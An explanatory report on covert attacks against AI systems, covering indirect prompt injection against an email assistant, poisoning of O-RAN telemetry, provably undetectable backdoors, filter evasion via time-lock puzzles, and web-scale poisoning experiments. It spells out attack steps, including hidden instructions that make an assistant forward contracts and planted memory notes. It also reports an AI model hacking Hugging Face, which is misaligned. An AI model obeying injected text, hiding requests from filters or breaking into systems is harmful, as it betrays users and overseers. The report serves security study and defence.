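# Hacking and Covert Cyberattacks Against AI Network Systems

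## What AI network systems are and how covert attacks on them work

An AI network system is an artificial-intelligence model together with the data, software, hardware and network connections that people use to train, serve and access it. The term covers chatbots that answer over the internet, AI assistants that handle mail or files, and the AI that mobile operators use to run their networks. Like any networked software, these systems have servers that need patches and passwords that thieves can steal. The AI model adds another weakness, because its behaviour comes from data that outsiders can often influence. In a covert attack, the attacker makes the insertion, the effect or the theft of data look like normal operation.

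Specialists tend to study the two kinds of weakness separately. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to older cybersecurity catalogues. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), has the same boundary, so it does not cover the theft of a model through a flawed network device. But an attacker can use either kind of weakness for the same goal, such as stealing a company's email through a badly patched server or through the AI that reads the email.

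### The parts of a mail assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI email assistant that summarises incoming messages, drafts replies, looks up documents and books meetings. The company rents access to the underlying model from its developer.

That model first learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it. NIST cites an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion parameters may take 11 trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models process. Developers scrape this text from the web and nobody can read it all, so anyone who publishes on the web may get material into the training data. Planting material there to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. For example, some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Later training uses much smaller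 sets of model answers and human ratings, often from many contributors, and a dishonest contributor can poison those too.

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so weights that a developer keeps secret are a target for theft. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can alter them and offer the altered version for download. That version may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. According to NIST, researchers have found backdoors that survive both a customer's further training and additional safety training.

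In this example, the weights stay on a hosting company's servers, and the assistant sends its requests there over the internet. The host's staff and software suppliers can access the machines. Other customers can query the model, and with enough answers they can attempt model extraction, which means recovering its parameters or abilities. Someone who can only watch the encrypted connection can still see the size and timing of the packets. Unintended signals like these are called side channels when they reveal protected information.

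The mail company's own software sits between the employee and the model. It adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each request. It then looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers, a step called retrieval. These documents come from the mail archive, shared folders and sometimes the web, so a job applicant can get text into the model's input by sending a CV, without an account on the company's network. The software also keeps notes between sessions, called its memory. The assistant writes some of these notes from what it has read, so outside text can enter the memory indirectly.

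Finally, tool connectors are software that lets the assistant use an outside service such as a calendar, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each connector includes a written description of its tool, which the model reads when choosing what to use. The connector's supplier therefore controls some of the model's input and also receives whatever the assistant sends to the tool.

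Connectors turn the assistant into an agent, an AI model that works in several steps and can act through tools. After each step, the software feeds the result back into the model's input and the model picks the next action. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents. It places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or stored state passes between parties with different levels of trust. By that definition, the mail assistant has a trust boundary almost everywhere its parts connect.

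### AI that runs communication networks

The second type of system is a mobile network built to the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) design, in which the operator connects radio equipment from different vendors through open interfaces. Two controllers manage the network, one within fractions of a second and the other over longer periods, and both can host third-party programs that use AI. These programs receive telemetry, the measurements reported by equipment across the network, and return control decisions. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) describes this as a closed loop in which the AI detects anomalies and adjusts policy based on the data it receives.

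An attacker can target much the same places as in the mail assistant, including the training data, the model's parameters, the query interface and the software supply chain. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, warns that manipulated training or live data can mislead either controller into harmful decisions, and that an attacker may inject such data through an interface with weak authentication. Most of this AI processes numbers, so the attacker usually has to falsify measurements rather than write a malicious email. That difference may shrink as operators add generative models, which can take in text from untrusted sources.

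### Why the model cannot tell an order from a document

When an employee asks for a summary of an email, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the body of the email into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence and has no separate input for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may comply. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI model reads while processing a task for someone else.

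Older software had a similar fault. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text arrives, so the database cannot parse that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because natural language has no grammar that separates code from data, as SQL does, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

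Developers can mark outside text with tags, or train a model to give it less weight. David C accepts that both make injection harder, but thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation* makes the strongest claim, that separation inside the model is impossible. The evidence it cites doesn't establish this, because it consists of measurements on current models.

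Ordinary access checks do not help much, because they only establish whether an account may perform an action. The mail assistant works under the employee's account, which may search the archive and send messages, so both actions pass whether the employee or a stranger's mail prompted them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it holds privileges and someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using them. The harm can also come entirely from the combination of actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that an agent can do damage through a series of actions, each of which it had permission to take.

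David C relays a rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then lose access to the archive and the ability to send mail. This is safe, but it makes the assistant much less useful.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify damage by which of three properties it affects, and NIST's *security* glossary entry gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means timely and reliable access to information.

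To breach the mail assistant's confidentiality, an attacker could send a message with hidden text that directs it to search the archive for contracts and forward them. To attack its integrity, an attacker could get a document with a false bank account number into a shared folder. When an employee asks where to pay a supplier, the assistant retrieves the document and quotes the number. A filter that looks for commands would miss this document because it contains no instructions. To attack availability, a sender could fill the inbox with sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model compute for as long as possible. Staff would notice that the assistant was slow and might well blame the load.

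AISI Japan sorts known attacks into 12 types and links each to the properties it can damage. Prompt injection, unusually, can damage all three. NIST adds a fourth goal for generative AI, misuse, in which a user bypasses restrictions set by the model's owner.

### Who attacks, and with what access

An attacker's options depend heavily on what they can access or control. NIST distinguishes between control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the model will read, and control of the model itself.

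Criminals want a quick return and mostly start from outside, where they can send mail, publish web pages and buy stolen passwords. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's 2025 investigations, groups with financial motives made up 41% of the attacker groups observed, down from 55% a year earlier. Espionage groups doubled their share to 16%. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, so they show who is active in general but are weak evidence of who targets AI.

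A competitor may need only a paid account to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. It can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. States have the money and patience to enter through a supplier and wait. Insiders start with access that the others have to gain. An engineer at the developer may be able to alter the model's weights, and an administrator at the host may be able to read the traffic. These groups overlap, since Mandiant's cases include North Korean IT workers who gained long-term access by getting hired.

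Autonomous AI agents are the newest type of attacker. An agent can attack from outside, at machine speed, or misuse access that its owner gave it. In July 2026, one such system broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI then said that its own models were responsible, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

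### Three ways of hiding

An attacker can hide the inserted text crudely, by making it white on a white page. Malicious instructions in a tool description that reads like routine documentation are harder to spot, because tool descriptions are supposed to contain directions for the model. A few poisoned pages need hardly any disguise among trillions of tokens of training text.

Attackers can also hide an attack by planting it well before it does harm. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. A false note in an assistant's memory has no effect until a related request retrieves it. Chu sorts attacks by how long they take: within a single model call, within a session, or across sessions, with a fourth class for those that sit in the weights or training data or have no distinct payload. None of the benchmarks in Chu's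 survey, which runs to April 2026, tests the last two classes, so defenders have the fewest measurements for slow attacks.

The theft itself can also look like ordinary traffic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which an application displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, so fetching the image sent the data to the attacker's server. Attackers extracting a model similarly hide their queries among those of paying customers, and someone who listens to a side channel may send nothing.

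### The course of an attack

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack on an agent into six stages. Applied to the mail assistant, one attack could run as follows.

1. Insertion: the attacker sends a mail with hidden text about how to handle invoices.
2. Exposure: an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the software places the message in the model's input.
3. Interpretation: the model treats the hidden text as an instruction and saves a note to memory.
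4. Action: three weeks later the employee asks about an invoice, the software recalls the note, and the assistant sends a copy of its answer to an outside address.
5. Persistence: the note stays in memory and works again with the next invoice. If the assistant exchanges messages with other agents, the instruction may spread to them.
6. Recovery: somebody notices, deletes the note and tries to establish which messages left the company.

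The stages do not strictly follow the numbered order, since the note gives the attacker persistence well before any harm occurs. The example shows why deleting the original mail after the third stage would achieve nothing. Researchers have also given recovery the least attention. Truong-Le and colleagues classed 16 of 452 published safeguards as corrective or recovery measures.

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues also pairs the place where an attacker inserts material with the event that triggers it. The most common pair, found in 33 of 284 attacks, was text in a tool description that took effect when the agent selected or called the tool. Another 28 attacks used outside content that took effect as soon as the agent processed it, and 10 used material written to memory that took effect when the agent recalled it. Truong-Le and colleagues stress that these figures cover only attacks researchers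 have written about. Attackers may well have other preferences.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried, but a real product may not meet those assumptions. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind found in parts of cryptography. Experiments let researchers control the conditions and show that a particular change caused a particular failure. The results hold for the models and attacks they chose, and NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, money or luck could do. Finding a weakness in a product establishes that real users were exposed to it, but whether any criminal used it is usually unknown. A break-in report shows that an attack happened, within the limits of the surviving records. Experts can estimate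 risks for which there are no data yet, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the experts' judgement.

Break-in reports also omit whatever nobody found. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, and intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor program, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they no longer have the record of entry when they discover an intruder who got in earlier than that. Some intruders also erase logs. Victims learned of the intrusion from an outside party in 34% of cases and from the attackers themselves in another 14%, but spies have no reason to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom.

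These figures cover only discovered intrusions, so the true durations are probably longer. The difference may be even larger for AI systems. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. If that happened to the mail assistant, the company would see an authorised account reading and sending mail in its logs, and would have little reason to call an investigator.

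## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors and filters

A company that rents or downloads a model could try to protect itself by testing the model before use or putting a filter in front of it. Cryptographers have proved that for some models neither precaution can be complete, however skilled the tester or the filter's designer. The proofs assume that certain calculations would take any computer too long, and ordinary encryption relies on similar assumptions.

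### A trigger that only its maker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, and to sell that service without the bank finding out.

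The firm can do this with digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. A signature scheme uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The owner of the secret key combines it with a message to produce a string of bits, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist.

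The firm treats each application as a string of bits with three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a block σ of n bits, which could be the least significant digits of various entries. If h is the honest classifier and vk is the verification key, the altered classifier h′ is:

- h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
- h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

If +1 means approval, the firm can get a loan approved by setting y to 0, signing (w, y) with its secret key and writing the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. On any input without a valid signature, h′ gives the same answer as h.

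To prove this, suppose the bank had an efficient way to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. By the formula, that input would contain a valid signature, so the bank would have forged one without the secret key and broken the signature scheme.

Random testing can find an ordinary backdoor whose trigger is a fixed pattern of 20 bits. A random input contains the pattern with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million, so a bank that ran three million random tests would have a 94% chance of hitting it. If the trigger is instead a 256-bit signature and each message has one valid signature, the probability per test falls to 2^−256, or about 10^−77. A bank that ran a billion tests a second for ten billion years would have a chance of roughly 3 in 10^51 of triggering the backdoor.

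Random testing would be equally unlikely to reveal a fixed 256-bit password. But anyone who read the classifier's code or saw one doctored application could learn the password and use it. The code of h′ contains only the verification key, and a signature copied from one application does not work on another.

Further training may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network as three copies that vote. A small change to any one weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the weights unchanged.

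Goldwasser and colleagues' first guarantee covers only black-box inspection, in which the inspector can only send inputs and look at the answers. They did not try to hide the signature-checking routine in this construction, so an inspector who can read the network might notice it and would then have good reason to reject the network.

### When the inspector can read every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for white-box inspection, where the inspector sees the whole model. Their proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The training algorithm fills that layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. In the main version, each hidden unit multiplies the input by numbers drawn from a normal distribution and takes the cosine of the result.

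The attacker runs this algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector. Adding the vector to an input shifts the angle inside each hidden unit's cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classification. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices that quantum-resistant encryption also relies on. A second version, for another type of hidden unit, assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

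A customer with proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data would still miss this backdoor, unless they also checked where the random numbers came from. The backdoor is less useful to the attacker than the signature version, though, because its secret vector is the same for every input. Anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction.

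In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more serious weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the secret vector can efficiently find misleading inputs that are stronger than the attacker's. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the secret vector gives the attacker little advantage over others.

One backdoor construction gives the attacker an advantage over everyone else and covers deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret vector and draws the first layer so that it almost cancels that vector. The attacker can then add the vector to an image to get a different image for which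 the network gives nearly the same output. If lattice problems are hard to solve, the attacker's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

Even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector detect this construction. When it compresses n inputs to m, the statistical distance between the altered and honest weights is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this bound is about 0.1, so a small chance of detection remains.

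Most customers download already trained models, which have no fixed random layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the proofs to trained image classifiers. Their attack adds a faint, sparse signal to the last layers and covers it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

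The choice of comparison matters because suppliers don't normally add noise to their weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not flag a noisy model that works properly, which seems right for a detector that looks for backdoors. But a customer who has a trusted original could reject any copy that differs from it.

The noisy reference model is there because nobody can describe mathematically what honestly trained weights look like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents another backdoor for modern networks and acknowledges that, for the same reason, it has no proof of full white-box undetectability.

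### Language models, and who could plant such a backdoor

The signature construction needs a model that can check signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that the backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that even an inspector with the weights cannot find an input that triggers it. This would defeat a common safety test, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Unelicitability is weaker than undetectability, because the inspector might still notice something odd in the weights.

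Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) aimed for full white-box undetectability in language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Existing obfuscation methods are very inefficient, and even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits.

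All these attackers control the weights or the training program. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is in a much weaker position. Kaneko proved this for the case where the secret rule enters training only through the labels, the answers paired with the training inputs. If training on such examples installs the rule in the model, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail as well.

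Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models learned it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's reconstructed it with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, the chance level, even with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

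So a cryptographic trigger is mainly a threat from suppliers, insiders and intruders who can alter a model, and much less from strangers who publish web pages. But the proof does not cover training texts that an attacker has optimised against a secret key. It also assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers, which may be hard to collect if the attacker rarely uses the backdoor.

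### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (so that totals wrap around, as on a clock) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new values of u and take the most common result. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repeats.

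A backdoored classifier is harder to correct because the attacker can corrupt every answer near a chosen input. For problems where the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, the defender therefore uses the classifier's answers elsewhere. The defender picks two points that are each random but lie on a straight line with the input, then extends the line through their two answers to estimate the answer at the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. This requires no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features.

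The method loses precision. In the basic version, getting an answer within δ of the correct value requires a classifier that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, the classifier has to be 2,000 times more precise than the defender's answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also proved versions for polynomial functions and for functions made up of a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. For the second type, the defender extracts the list of patterns from the suspect model and measures the strength of each on fresh data, which yields a complete clean model.

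These guarantees require the suspect model only to have good average accuracy, which the defender can test. They also assume that the task has a simple mathematical form and that the inputs follow a known distribution. There is no reason to think that summarising email meets those conditions, so the mail assistant's owner could not rely on these proofs.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a simpler defence, which adds a little noise to copies of the input and averages the classifier's answers over them. This neutralises backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

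### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether an input is a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker first chooses an honest function from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

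A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the input. A rare backdoor will probably not show up in those samples, so the new models give the answer they would give without a backdoor, and the suspect model's different answer exposes the trigger.

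With realistic computing power, this defence works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes allow defences that need much less computation. For decision trees of limited size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because random inputs seldom reach the deep branches where a rare backdoor must be. But for general circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

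The positive results depend heavily on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose both the trigger and the original function, they could make the honest and backdoored cases look the same. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so defense is likely to be harder in practice than in the game.

### Why a faster filter must miss some prompts

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. To be affordable, the filter usually has to use much less computing power than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no such filter can work.

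The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve. In the standard version, the solver squares a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to skip most of the work. The attack then has four steps:

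1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent message. Such models normally choose among likely words at random, and the attacker supplies the disguised bits in place of the random numbers.
3. The filter receives a message that it cannot distinguish from other innocent messages without solving the puzzle, and it does not have time to do that.
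4. The guarded model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter must let through a large variety of innocent prompts. It doesn't depend on who sent the prompt, so the result also applies to instructions hidden in an email.

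The fourth step is the weak point because no ordinary model searches polite messages for puzzles. Somebody would have to build or train a model to do so, which would in effect give it a backdoor. An attacker could ask an agent that runs code to do the decoding, but that request would be visible to the filter. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

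They also proved two variants that hold even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In the first, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The second concerns filters that check the model's answers. It applies when the harm in an answer is itself very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients, but not when an answer plainly contains a stolen password. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this second variant in a more general framework.

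Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe. This is right if "safe" means a guarantee for every possible model and prompt. A filter that stops most real attacks may still be worth having, and only measurements can show whether a given filter does.

### What the proofs leave open

These results prove that an attacker with enough access could plant a certain kind of backdoor, but they do not show how often such attacks happen or whether anyone has carried one out in a product. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none, because customers would not expect to find a well-made backdoor. However, an attacker does not need a cryptographic backdoor if customers never inspect their models.

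The proofs also don't show that cruder backdoors are hard to find. Kaneko repeated three published poisoning attacks designed to evade particular detectors. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised new ones with 79–90% accuracy, and a defender with comparable labelled examples reconstructed the rules with 80–88% accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether practical scanners can find such backdoors without being given the examples.

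## Experiments with poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker must control a model's weights or its training program to plant the cryptographic backdoors described above. Researchers have planted many cruder backdoors in the laboratory by altering only some of the training examples.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

The idea goes back to image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who, like the bank in the loan example, judges an outside firm's classifier by its accuracy. They built a classifier for US road signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The method works roughly like this:

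1. The attacker copies some training images, adds the sticker to each copy and changes the label to the desired wrong answer.
2. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on all the examples. For ordinary images, the shape and colour of the sign predict the label. For the altered copies they predict the wrong label, and only the sticker predicts the right one.
3. The network has room for both rules, so it learns to classify signs normally unless it detects the sticker.
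4. The customer tests the network on images without stickers. The extra rule has no effect on them, so the test score hardly changes.

The network trained with a yellow sticky note as its trigger lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Earlier poisoning attacks had often made a model worse at its normal task, which a customer would notice. Gu and colleagues then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25% on average.

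A language model's training examples are documents, and the "label" is the text that comes next. If a rare phrase is always followed by a certain kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase.

The second step also explains why diluting the poison may not help. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. When a model trains on the poisoned examples alone, nothing in the data shows which of their features goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so training on both teaches the model to link the bad behaviour to the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data in isolation could therefore wrongly conclude that it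 is harmless.

### How outsiders can reach the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways for an outsider to get poisoned material into data that somebody else collects.

One attack is to buy expired domains. In the image datasets Carlini and colleagues studied, each web address comes with a fixed caption, and the new owner of a domain can serve any image to go with it. They calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would cost $60 a year. Far fewer images may be enough. When they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains but served no images from them. Over six months, they logged more than 800 dataset downloads that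 an attacker could have poisoned.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month. The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and expect that limits on editing and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

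Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which show whether an image has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper have no hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode images. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended saving articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits.

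They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets, and found none.

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from general web crawls, where an attacker cannot know which pages a developer will use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

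An attacker would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, which is feasible with automation. However, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and they acknowledge that spam protection they could not see may block many attempts. They also tested only one open set of filters, and large AI companies may use stricter ones. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish from the poisoned text but left about two-thirds of false claims in place.

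### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

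The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. To separate the effect of model size from that of data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They tested each combination of model and data size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random points in training, and ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

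Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. They had every model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

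The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The poisoned share of the data was:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, yet the attack worked about as well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller proportion of poisoned text.

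The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, they poisoned a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The second test planted a harmful behaviour, but this kind of attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which developers guard more closely than web text.

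Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues taught the model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. However, this training relied on knowing what the backdoor did, which a real developer would have to guess.

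### From gibberish to harmful actions

A chatbot that produces gibberish when it sees a strange word is little more than a nuisance, and an attacker would usually want something more useful. Anthropic described the behaviour as "low-stakes" in its account of the experiment. The team chose it because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic also noted that earlier studies had found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules.

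A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent that operates a computer through typed commands download a program from the attacker's server and run it. This behaviour could do serious damage, and the attacker could replace the program at any time without touching the model again.

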